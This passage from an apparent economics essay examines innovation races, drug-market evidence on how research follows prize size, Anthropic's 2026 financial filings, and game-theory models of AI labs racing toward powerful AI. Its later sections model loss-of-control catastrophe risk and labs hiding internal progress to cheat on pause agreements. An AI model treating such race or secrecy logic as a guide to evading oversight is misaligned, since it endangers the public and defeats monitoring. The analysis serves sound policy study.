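Both worries apply to the most advanced AI models. Entry costs billions of dollars, as SpaceX's $40 billion of debt for chips suggests, and only a few companies are near the frontier. Gilbert discusses the economist John Sutton's argument that where firms must sink large sums before they can compete, only a few can earn enough to justify the expense. *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria*, a survey by Polo, adds that the number of firms a market can sustain also depends on its size and on how fiercely they compete on price.

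A large enough prize can justify spending billions to enter. In the simple contest, a fourth firm joins if entry costs less than a sixteenth of the prize, V. If the prize were worth $1 trillion in total, that threshold would be $62.5 billion. Amodei describes a prize of trillions of dollars *a year*. On those numbers, the cost of entry alone shouldn't keep outsiders away, and we would expect many firms at the frontier if the simple contest held.

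Perhaps investors expect a much smaller prize than Amodei does, or perhaps money can't quickly buy a place at the frontier because a newcomer also needs experienced researchers and chips, which are both scarce. These shortages make the second explanation plausible, and if it is right, newcomers are unlikely to fully replace a departing competitor for at least a few years. Most of the replacement would have to come from companies already in the race. In the simple contest with a field of three or four, those companies replace roughly a quarter to a half of the lost effort, but these figures are not estimates for AI.

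The prize in AI isn't fixed, which is one reason for caution. Ozdenoren and Erkurt say their model only partly fits AI laboratories, because a company's earnings depend on how good its own system is and more than one company can profit. The less one company's success takes from the others, the less reason they have to change their plans when it leaves.

### When one firm is far ahead

The models above treat all firms as equally close to the discovery, but real firms build up knowledge. In models by Fudenberg and colleagues in 1983 and by Harris and Vickers in 1985, which Gilbert reviews, a firm is certain to succeed once its total research passes some threshold. Firms that are level compete hard, but one that falls far enough behind knows it can't win and gives up. The leader can then work at the pace it would choose if it were alone. Gilbert compares the leader to a sailing boat that only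 has to keep blocking the wind of the boats behind it.

The effect of a competitor leaving an innovation race depends on which one leaves. If a firm far behind closes its laboratory, the leader's pace doesn't change, so the discovery isn't delayed even though nobody replaces that firm. If the leader's only close rival quits, the leader can slow down, which may delay the discovery. If the leader quits, firms that had given up have a reason to start again. They may eventually spend as much as the leader did, but first they have to learn what it already knew, unless they hire its staff.

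A firm that falls behind has less reason to give up when luck affects the outcome. Harris and Vickers modelled this in 1987 as a contest between two firms for a patent. *On the Trail of Lost Pennies* (2022), a mathematical study of such games, credits them with the name "tug-of-war". In their model, a technological advantage helps a firm, but its effect is uncertain, and both firms adjust their effort to their relative progress. The lagging firm can catch up or overtake the leader, but in most models of this type the leader is more likely to win, because completing a stage gives it a reason to spend at least as much as before.

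In simulations from 2003 that Gilbert also discusses, Doraszelski made a firm's chance of success depend on both its current spending and its accumulated knowledge. A leader with a lot of knowledge can reduce its spending, while a laggard may work harder to catch up. If each addition to knowledge helps less than the last, the laggard always outspends the leader. The laggard's exit would then remove more current research than its position suggests.

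AI looks more like a race in which laggards keep trying. The gaps between developers are short and the lead changes regularly, which would be unlikely if a modest lead made everyone else give up. A company could still fall too far behind to catch up, for example if the leader used its AI systems to speed up its research.

The effect of an exit also depends on whether the remaining firm already sells a competing product. Suppose Alder sells the only treatment for the liver disease. A better pill would replace some of its own sales, so Alder has less to gain from it than a newcomer would. In a 1983 model by Reinganum, an established firm has little reason to invest if a challenger is unlikely to succeed, but as much reason as the challenger if the challenger is likely to make the old treatment worthless. A challenger's exit can therefore remove the established firm's main reason to do research,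 and the firm may cut back instead of filling the gap.

### Do real firms race?

American competition authorities act as if losing a competitor can slow research. Gilbert reports that they challenged 109 mergers between 2000 and 2003 and cited harm to innovation as a reason in 41. But a merger differs somewhat from an exit, because the merged company can keep both laboratories running.

The evidence Gilbert reviews modestly supports this view for new products. Some studies suggest that product innovation is stronger in more competitive markets, and there is little evidence that monopoly encourages it. Large firms seem to benefit more from cheaper ways of making things, since they can apply the saving to more output. Dogwood's exit would therefore worry someone hoping for a new pill more than someone hoping for a cheaper way to make an existing one.

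These studies don't measure how the remaining firms respond when one quits. They mostly compare markets with more or less competition. Because a promising field attracts both firms and research money, the number of firms can seem to drive research when the real cause is the field's scientific promise. Gilbert also complains that studies rarely account for the conditions that matter in theory, such as how well patents protect an invention.

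Programming competitions are easier to study, because the prize and the number of entrants are known. Ozdenoren and Erkurt note that Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani used contests on the website TopCoder to study a trade-off in which extra contestants discourage one another but also provide more independent attempts at the problem. When a contestant leaves, the others may therefore try harder, but there is one fewer chance of an unusually good answer. TopCoder contestants spend their time before they know who will win, so they are more like firms that pay up front. Even so, we can't safely assume that drug companies or AI developers behave the same way.

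A direct test would measure whether firms change their research budgets because a rival has changed its own. Budgets can also rise and fall together because firms react to the same news. If a new discovery makes liver disease look easier to treat, Alder and Birch may both spend more without reacting to each other. If a trial shows that the molecule is toxic, Dogwood may quit and the others may cut back for the same reason, which would look like a replacement share below zero. The most informative exits are unrelated to the field's prospects, as when campaigners force out a firm that still believed in its pill.

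## How closely does research follow the size of the prize?

In the simple contest, halving the prize cut the drug firms' total effort by two-thirds. Theory can't show whether real firms react that strongly, and their reaction is hard to measure because a good drug creates its own market. If sales and research rise together, either could be the cause. Economists therefore study changes in market size that drug companies didn't cause.

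### Ageing patients and new vaccines

Acemoglu and Linn, in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), used the ageing of America's baby boomers to study how market size affects the number of new drugs. For each of 33 categories of drug, they estimated how much people of each age spend, then calculated how the market would have changed between 1970 and 2000 if only the numbers and incomes of people in each age group had changed. When this potential market grew by 1 percent, regulators approved about 4 percent more new drugs, not counting generics.

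Actual sales also rose by about 4 percent for each 1 percent of growth in the potential market, so new drugs roughly kept pace with actual sales, an elasticity of about 1. The result held up when Acemoglu and Linn allowed for public research funding and for the years of life lost to each disease. It was weaker when they gave small drug categories the same weight as large ones. The estimated rise in new drugs then fell from 4 percent to 1.8 percent, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

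Finkelstein, in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), looked at three American policies that made vaccines against six diseases more profitable. A compensation fund announced in 1986 protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991, health officials recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants. In 1993, Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, began to cover flu vaccination in full. Finkelstein compared these diseases with others that the policies didn't affect. The policies led firms to start 1.2 to 1.3 extra clinical trials a year for each affected disease, on top of the usual 0.5 or so. The increase began about a year after each policy and lasted through the end of her data in 1999.

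The response looks much smaller in dollars. Firms spent about 6 cents more a year on research for each extra dollar of yearly revenue they could expect. If a vaccine sells $500 million a year, doubling its market would add about $30 million a year of research, and halving it would remove about $15 million (assuming firms respond equally strongly in both directions). Finkelstein suggests this is partly because firms have only a few candidates they can easily and cheaply put into trials.

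Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014) give the lowest estimate, an elasticity of 0.23, in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*. They used sales in 14 countries between 1997 and 2007, predicted the size of each market from population, deaths and national income, and counted only drugs with a new active ingredient. On average, an additional $2.5 billion of revenue brings about one more new drug.

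### Why the estimates differ

Part of the gap comes from which sales the researchers counted. Filson, Van Nuys and colleagues (2025), in *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation*, point out that a dollar of sales in America brings in more profit than a dollar elsewhere. If sales outside America prompted no research, the elasticity of 0.23 for worldwide sales would become 0.58 for American sales.

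Research also responds more strongly in the short run than in the long run. When Medicare began to cover prescription drugs in the 2000s, early-stage trials rose quickly in the fields that gained most, and Blume-Kohout and Sood estimated elasticities from 2.4 to 4.7. Filson and colleagues treat these as short-run figures. The first burst of research leads to more competing drugs, which makes further research less attractive. In a model that Filson published in 2012, the number of research programmes nearly triples when every country abandons price controls, then settles at about 50 percent above its old level. For the long run, the review suggests a range of 0.25 to 1.5.

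The table shows what these numbers imply if the elasticity stays constant.

| Estimate | Elasticity | New drugs if revenue doubles | New drugs if revenue halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues, worldwide sales | 0.23 | +17% | −15% |
| The same, upper limit for American sales | 0.58 | +49% | −33% |
| Acemoglu and Linn, actual sales | 1 | +100% | −50% |
| Top of the long-run range | 1.5 | +183% | −65% |

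The simple contest's two-thirds cut is at the top of this range. But the elasticity probably isn't constant, because large cuts reduce research proportionally more than small ones. Filson and colleagues converted the results of a simulation by Abbott and Vernon from prices into revenue, and got an elasticity of about 0.6 for price cuts of 10 to 25 percent and about 1.4 for cuts of 40 to 50 percent. A small cut leaves most projects worth pursuing, but research stops altogether if the price falls to the cost of making the pill, because there is no profit left.

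Research spending can also change more than the number of new drugs does. Dubois and colleagues suggest that their elasticity is low partly because firms duplicate one another's work and the easy discoveries run out. If research budgets double along with revenue but produce only 17 percent more drugs, each drug costs about 70 percent more to develop. Halving the prize might likewise halve research budgets but slow the technology much less, reducing the number of new drugs by only 15 percent.

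The prize also seems to affect some kinds of research more than others. Finkelstein found no clear rise in animal tests or patents, though her data on both were poorer than her data on clinical trials. Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, in *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, found that Medicare's drug coverage had no causal effect on biomedical research over the following decade. A smaller prize might therefore mean fewer trials while the underlying science, much of it publicly funded, continued. AI companies pay for much of their own frontier research, so a smaller prize may affect the underlying science more in AI.

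### A prize that was supposed to shrink

Most of these studies cover markets that grew. The Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 American law, looked like a chance to study a shrinking market, because it lets the government negotiate the prices Medicare pays for some drugs. The industry's trade association told a court that the law would drastically slow innovation, but AstraZeneca's finance chief told investors that its impact would be "manageable".

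*Research and development intensity and the Inflation Reduction Act's prescription drug provisions* (Frank and Graham, 2025) compared large companies that depended heavily on Medicare before the law with others that depended on it less. If the law had discouraged research, the first group should have cut back relative to the second. Instead, its research grew slightly more, although the difference was statistically clear on only one of the paper's two main kinds of measure.

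This is weak evidence that firms ignore a shrinking prize, because the prize may hardly have shrunk. The law also limits what patients pay, which increases demand, and a drug doesn't face negotiation until 9 or 13 years after approval, depending on its type. The data end in December 2024, a year before the first negotiated prices took effect. The sample would also miss a small biotech company that gave up on a project because of the law.

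### What AI companies earn and what they hope for

A drug company can predict the number of elderly patients ten years ahead. Investors in AI companies have much less information for predicting demand, and they hope for far more than these companies earn now.

Anthropic, a leading developer, disclosed its finances in filings for its stock-market listing. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 47 percent from the second. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* puts revenue for all of 2025 at only $4.59 billion. Revenue here means money that customers have paid or owe for services. It didn't cover the company's costs in the third quarter, when Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second.

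Anthropic's net losses are much larger, at $23.3 billion for the quarter and $104 billion for the first nine months of the year. They are a poor measure of how the business is doing, because much of the loss reflects investors' growing hopes for the company. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* attributes $94 billion of the nine-month loss to an accounting adjustment for financing agreements. The blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised money through notes that convert into shares, and had to record a loss when the shares became more valuable.

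Those hopes are high. According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, investors expected Anthropic to be valued at about $1.5 trillion, roughly 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. They had talked of $2 trillion in August, before growth slowed.

Anthropic has also promised to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. About $70 billion falls due within 12 months, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* puts the company's cash and short-term investments at $132 billion. The rest depends on revenue or funding that Anthropic doesn't yet have.

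Anthropic's spending commitments are future sales for its suppliers. They include about $161 billion for Broadcom, $121 billion for Google, up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX and $110 billion for Amazon. Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic and resell its models. Google and Meta are spending so much on data centres that they too are looking for new capital. If Anthropic's customers spend less than it expects, several companies' expected sales could fall at once. The International Monetary Fund has warned of falling share prices, debts that are harder to repay and promised revenue that never arrives.

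### Can competition shrink the prize?

Rivals can shrink a prize without any new law, by copying the winner and undercutting its price. A firm can earn roughly its monthly sales from a discovery, times its profit margin, times the number of months before others catch up. If Alder can sell $1 billion of its liver pill a month, keep half as profit and stay ahead for a year, it earns $6 billion. If Birch brings out a close copy after four months, Alder earns $2 billion. If the threat of the copy also forces Alder to cut its margin to a quarter of sales from the start, it earns $1 billion.

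AI models are easier to imitate than most pills. A rival can train its model on the leader's outputs, a method called distillation, and avoid repeating much of the leader's work. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so many companies can offer the same one and compete on price. TechCentral.ie cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. One open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, costs half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

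Prices have fallen accordingly. The investment research company Morningstar calculates that the price of having AI process a fixed amount of text, at a fixed level of performance, fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents now. Cheaper computing and better methods presumably explain part of this 97 percent drop, but competition makes it harder for developers to keep the savings as profit. OpenAI cut the price of one flagship model by 80 percent in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 percent in September.

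A price cut can reduce profit by a much larger percentage than revenue. Suppose a developer has $100 in revenue, spends $60 on running its models and keeps $40. If it cuts prices by 10 percent and sells no more than before, it keeps $30, a quarter less. A drug company whose pills cost almost nothing to make would lose only about a tenth of its profit from the same cut. The drug studies measure how research responds to revenue, so they may understate how strongly AI research would respond to a price war.

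When knowledge leaks from a leading firm to its rivals, the effect on research is less predictable. If Birch can learn from Alder's former chemists, Alder has less reason to pay for discoveries and may do less research, but Birch's research becomes cheaper, so it may do more.

### When competition speeds research up

The argument so far assumes that a firm would earn nothing without the prize. A firm already in the market compares the prize with what it would earn if it didn't innovate, and competition can reduce those earnings even more than it reduces the prize. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) models this comparison. The invented numbers below show how it works for a firm that is level with its rival and one that is a step behind.

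| Firm | Competition | Earns if it stands still | Earns if it moves up a step | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | Gentle | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| Level with its rival | Fierce | 10 | 90 | 80 |
| One step behind | Gentle | 5 | 40 | 35 |
| One step behind | Fierce | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Fierce competition lowers every figure in the two earnings columns, yet it gives a firm that is level with its rival more reason to innovate, because getting ahead would let it escape the price war. A firm that is behind loses interest in innovating, because it can hope only to catch up and join that war.

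Competition also changes how many firms are in each position. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to try to get ahead, so many industries stay level, and a little more competition makes them innovate faster. When it is intense, one firm soon pulls ahead and the others have little reason to try to catch up. Innovation should therefore rise and then fall as competition increases.

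Aghion and colleagues found this inverted U among 311 companies listed in London between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Patenting peaked in industries with margins of about 5 percent. On their fitted curve, it was about 36 percent lower at margins of 10 percent and about 44 percent lower at zero margins. Because successful inventions can themselves raise margins, the researchers also used changes in competition that came from privatisation, the European single market and rulings by the British competition authority, and they found the same shape.

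Only the falling half of that curve could act as a brake, and the evidence for it is weaker than the neat shape suggests. When Aghion and colleagues used research spending instead of patents, they had fewer data and the result was not statistically significant. Their sample also leaves out unlisted start-ups. The evidence on new products that Gilbert reviewed a year later fits the rising half better. The curve also ignores patent protection, which matters here because imitation does more damage where protection is weak.

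The leading AI developers look like the level firms in the model. None has stayed on top for long, and Anthropic made more than 80 percent of its third-quarter revenue from models less than six months old. If it stopped improving them, most of that revenue would soon be at risk. According to thezvi, the company says in its filing that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at its main plan, which is to have AI help build better AI. Cheap imitators therefore give the leaders a reason to hurry. A price war is more likely to discourage a company that is well behind and can hope only to match products that others already sell at lower prices. Even then, some developers of open models may continue because they have other reasons to, such as selling cloud services.

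### Has investment fallen?

Anthropic's purchase commitments, which make up part of the $895.4 billion, rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion. Its spending on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026 rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, from a year earlier. Customer demand exceeded its computing capacity, so it bought another $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. Beyond the commitments in its filing, it plans to spend $125 billion to $150 billion on Google's chips.

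One company's figures show that very large price cuts and a boom in spending can happen together. At a fixed level of performance, prices fell so far that usage had to grow 34-fold to keep revenue constant. Customers also moved to better models instead of buying the same performance for less, so the average price fell less. These figures can't show how price competition affects the whole field, and investment might have grown even faster without it.

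Imitators can take a large share of use without taking the same share of revenue. On Vercel, a platform that passes developers' requests to different AI models, open models processed 13 percent of the text in April and more than half in August, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money customers spent there.

Falling margins slow research only if they reduce the total profit that firms expect. Alder's prize fell from $6 billion to $1 billion, but a market six times as large would restore it. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, argues that even a 90 percent price cut would not shrink total spending on AI while usage keeps growing at its current pace. That is a claim about revenue, and profit could still fall, because serving ten times as much use takes more computing. Anthropic's third quarter is a mild example, with revenue up by nearly half and an operating profit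 turning into a loss. (A $2 billion charge for matching donations was also part of that loss.)

If usage stopped growing while prices kept falling, the drop in revenue should start to slow research, though perhaps gradually. Anthropic has to pay for much of its computing whether customers use it or not. It might sign fewer new computing contracts, which would slow research later. In the meantime, a company with too few customers and a long lease could use its idle chips for more research.

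## Does a shared danger make rivals slow down too?

In the races so far, the worst that could happen to Alder was to lose the prize and the money it had spent on research. Suppose that a death in any firm's trial would lead regulators everywhere to ban the whole class of compounds. All four firms would then lose their chance at the $6 billion, whichever of them ran the trial.

Alder can finish a month sooner by skipping some safety tests. This raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point, which is worth $30 million, but it raises the chance of a ban by one percentage point. The added risk of a ban costs the four firms $60 million on average, of which Alder bears a quarter, or $15 million. Alder therefore skips the tests and gains $15 million, while its rivals lose $75 million between them. If all four do the same, nobody gets ahead and a ban becomes four percentage points more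 likely.

Many people who build AI fear a disaster in which developers lose control of a very capable system. Every company would have a reason to avoid this, so one company's restraint might encourage others to hold back too. That depends on what rivals can see, how they can respond and how bad they think the danger is.

### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman began this line of work with *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report that became a journal article in 2016. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of ability and chooses how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus care wins. The chance of disaster is one minus the winner's care.

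In the model's equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choices. Suppose ability ranges from 0 to 1, and each team thinks that losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows how able anyone is, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. If two teams know each other's abilities, the chance rises to 67 percent, because teams that know they are close in ability take fewer precautions to stay ahead.

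Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total, they spend more of it on speed, and disaster becomes more likely. So if one of five firms closed and the other four took over all its money and staff, the replacement share would be 1, but the field would become safer because the four would put a larger part of the total into safety.

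With enough firms, each keeps racing even though it expects success to do it more harm than good. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda as explaining that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it takes part, so the firm may as well race and hope to win. When there are few firms, giving each of them more resources, such as computing power, can lower the risk because they spend some of those resources on safety, so restricting resources doesn't always help.

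### What makes a lab accept a delay?

Gan quantifies the conflict between what is good for one lab and what is good for all of them. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate AI engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to use for making their AI more capable.

More capable models are more dangerous to train and to use. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces that danger. A slower lab therefore knows more about how to control each level of capability when it reaches it, but also spends longer at that level. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the profits of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a prize, and labs that finish the takeoff period sooner are more likely to win it.

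Let V be the reduction in danger if every lab took one month longer. When V is 1 percent, the extra month makes survival about 1 percent more likely. A common rule designed to maximise the labs' joint profits would keep delaying them as long as

V ≥ r

Here r is the monthly discount rate, the fraction of its value that a payoff loses by arriving a month later. A lab that decides for itself accepts the month only if

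V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize as a share of everything the labs stand to earn. The labs keep the rest no matter who wins.

Gan sets r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. A lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals then has a 55 percent chance of the prize, instead of one in three. If a lab delays by a month on its own, it loses 0.25 percent of its expected earnings because the payoff comes later, and another 2.5 percent because its odds are worse. But its delay removes only a third of V, because the other two labs still create their share of the danger. V must therefore reach three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent, for the lab to accept the delay. Under a common rule, all three labs slow down together and their odds don't change, so a V of 0.25 percent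 is enough.

The table shows what follows for the whole takeoff period.

| | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, if speed didn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

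A voluntary promise to follow the common rule would not last. At that slow pace, another month of delay is worth only 0.25 percent, so each lab would gain by speeding up again. For the same reason, Gan expects the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 to have little effect on speed, since it covers safety checks but does not limit each lab's pace.

These inputs are scenarios, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. Gan then chose κ so that the labs would spend half their computing on research. The model therefore shows how strong competition for the prize would have to be to make labs race this fast, but it can't show that competition has this effect on real labs.

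With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent. A racing lab would then accept a month's delay once V reached 1.7 percent, which is still about seven times what the common rule requires. The contest for the prize also explains less of the difference. Removing it closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule in the 75 percent scenario, but 69 percent of the gap in the 25 percent one. (Both figures are lower if each lab first has to take full account of the danger it creates.)

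If the labs put the risk from a full-speed takeoff below about 12 percent, they would use more than half their computing power for research even if speed had no effect on who won. Surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though not for a full-speed takeoff specifically. A lab that shared those estimates would need much less competition to make it hurry.

### When one of three labs slows down

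If one lab cuts its research to 0.06 percent of its computing, the level set by the common rule, and the other two are free to react, they cut theirs from 50 percent to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. Likewise, a milder limit of 10 percent applied to one lab achieves 30 percent of the reduction it would achieve if applied to all three.

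The replacement share here is about −0.6, because the restrained lab cuts the share of its computing spent on research by about 50 percentage points and its two rivals cut theirs by 15 each. Yet the frontier barely slows. By Gan's formula, a lab that spends 35 percent of its computing on research finishes in about 20 months instead of 18, partly because its computing power keeps growing.

The rivals' reaction also does little to reduce the risk, lowering the chance of catastrophe by only four percentage points. If they had stayed at 50 percent, the chance would still have fallen to about 61 percent, because the restrained lab had been creating a third of the danger.

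In this model, the shared danger doesn't itself make rivals slow down when one lab does. Each lab's research adds the same danger whatever the others do, so hurrying is as risky for the rivals as before. But with one competitor further behind, each remaining lab is more likely to win the prize. It therefore expects to earn more and has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. An extra month's lead may also improve its odds of winning by more than before, which is a reason to speed up.

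Which reason is stronger depends on the size of the prize. After a small cut by one lab, the others slow down if

Π/B > N(N − 2)

where Π is the prize and B is what each lab keeps whoever wins. If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up. With two labs, any prize is large enough to make the other slow down. With three, it has to be more than half of everything the labs stand to earn, and with four, more than two-thirds. Gan's main scenario puts the prize at exactly half, so the other two labs wouldn't react to a small cut at all. They slow down after a drastic one because it improves their odds so much.

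Here a bigger prize makes every lab race harder from the start, but it also makes the others more likely to slow down when one of them does. This complicates the claim that a bigger prize leads others to fill more of the gap. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about how rivals react. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, their model implies that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. A government project that put safety first could have the same effect on private firms.

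In Gan's model, a lab that closes has a larger effect than one that slows down. With two labs instead of three, each uses only 11 percent of its computing for research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. This result rests on the debatable assumption that two labs working at a given pace create as much total danger as three. Under that assumption, each of the two bears half the danger it adds instead of a third, and it accepts a month's delay once V reaches 5 percent. If each lab instead created a fixed amount of danger, V would have to reach 7.5 percent, not much below the 8.3 percent for three labs.

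### Publishing everything at once

The race in Gan's model also ends if every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. All the labs then work from the same frontier, so working faster no longer improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. Each lab's research also moves everyone's frontier, so the lab takes account of all the danger its work creates. As under the common rule, each lab accepts a month's delay whenever V is at least r, and average research falls to 0.06 percent.

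This works only if labs publish all their research immediately. A lab that publishes six months late has a six-month head start, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to rush it. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings too, and criminals, who might misuse the published methods. The only danger it includes is AI escaping its developers' control.

When all the labs publish, they are in effect following a common rule. A lab that published alone would help its rivals advance and learn nothing from them in return.

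### Stopping where a rival can see it

In Gan's model, each lab chooses a pace once and keeps to it, so it can't wait to see what the others do, as real companies can. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused as well, and he replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

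In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms developing a technology. Each firm decides when to stop and can't restart afterward. Only the leader's development creates danger. Once both firms have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning money from what they have built.

As the technology advances, it eventually becomes so dangerous that even a firm with no active rival would rather stop than develop it further. Suppose Alder and Birch reach that point together and can see each other's decisions immediately. If Alder stops, Birch has no reason to carry on alone, so it stops too. Alder can predict this, so it can safely stop first. In every equilibrium, development stops at or before this point.

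The table uses one of the paper's numerical examples, with a year as the unit of time. While anyone is still developing the technology, disaster arrives after one year on average. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 25 percent a year, and the discount rate is 10 percent a year.

| What happens | Value to Alder, in years of current profit |
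|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.2 |
| Alder stops but Birch never does | 0.7 |

If Birch would immediately see Alder stop, Alder has little to lose by stopping first. Even a 5 percent chance that Birch will follow makes stopping worthwhile.

Stopping is harder when each firm is slow to learn what the other has done. Until Birch notices that Alder has stopped, it keeps taking Alder's customers and risking a disaster. If the delay is long enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, although the firms could also settle on one in which they stop. If the delay is shorter, each firm would still prefer to stop second, because it gains a small lead before it learns that its rival has stopped. The firms may then go past the safe point, but by less as the delay shrinks.

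Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can do harm when the firms don't trust each other. Suppose, in the same example, that each firm thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that the other is the kind that would ever stop. If news takes more than about 28 months on average, both can stop on an agreed date, because waiting to check on the other would be too dangerous. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, each prefers to keep going until it sees the other stop, so neither stops and disaster is certain. If it takes less than 7 months, a firm can gain by stopping first. An inspection scheme that cut the delay from three years to one would therefore make things worse, while one that cut it to three months could help.

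Even a rational rival might not slow down, because a company that sincerely believed the danger was negligible would behave the same way as one that never stops.

Much of this optimism depends on the danger ending when development stops. If the technology remained dangerous after both firms had stopped, stopping would only prevent the danger from growing. Fudenberg and Koh show that in that case, a severe but steady danger gives firms no reason to stop. A higher level of background danger can prolong the race, because firms that already expect to lose everything have less to protect.

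### Low, medium and high danger

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can pause and resume whenever they like. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger as long as the leading firm stays level with safety research. If it gets ahead, the danger lasts until safety research catches up, even if both firms pause.

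The firms can race at full speed or keep pace with safety. If α is the rate at which a firm's profits grow from its own progress at full speed, β the rate at which they shrink from its rival's, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed, two numbers decide the outcome:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

The smaller number is how much faster each firm's profits grow if both race instead of keeping pace. The larger is how much faster one firm's profits grow if it races and its rival doesn't change its behaviour. The next table compares both numbers with the danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate of disaster, for α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2.

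| Danger of racing | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing is an equilibrium |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing and keeping pace are both equilibria |
| Above 1 | Keeping pace is an equilibrium but constant racing is not |

When danger is low, both firms earn more by racing, even after allowing for the risk. When it is high, a leader gains by waiting for safety research even if its rival never slows down. At intermediate levels of danger, both would be better off keeping pace with each other, but neither can make that happen alone. With a discount rate of 3 and a danger of 0.9, keeping pace forever is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing is worth 0.345, measured against its current profit. If Alder slows down while Birch is set on racing, Alder loses its position and the danger soon returns.

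A campaign that persuaded Alder to slow down could therefore have very different effects in two equally dangerous fields. If both firms expect restraint, Birch catches up and then moves at Alder's slower pace. If both expect a race, Birch carries on and Alder soon regrets slowing down. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient investors all make restraint easier to sustain. But if the frontier is already far ahead of safety research, both firms keep racing because they would lose too much by waiting for it to catch up.

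Companies can also use a model internally for months before they release it, so rivals may learn of its abilities late. Suppose Alder and Birch have agreed not to race, and either will race as soon as it finds that the other has cheated. Keeping the agreement is worth 0.40 to Alder. Cheating is worth 0.345 if Birch notices at once and 0.417 if Birch never notices, so a long enough delay makes cheating the better choice. Once Birch finds out and starts racing, it can't catch up with a rival that is also at full speed, so Alder keeps the lead it built in secret.

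Openness affects whether the firms keep pace with each other only when the danger is moderate. When the danger is low, no amount of openness makes them keep pace, and when it is high, they can do so however long the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could let outside evaluators track progress inside their laboratories and report it before release. One such evaluator is METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

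Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a similar pattern for two countries that want to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Each can race or pause. A country that pauses is slower but can still win, and if a country that raced wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Each country's choice depends mainly on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be.

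Suppose the two countries are level, the loser gets nothing, and a small lead matters a lot. By the paper's formulas, both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those figures, each pauses only if it expects the other to pause. If the loser kept 30 percent of the winner's benefit, the figures would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so sharing the gains from AI could lead countries to pause over a less severe catastrophe.

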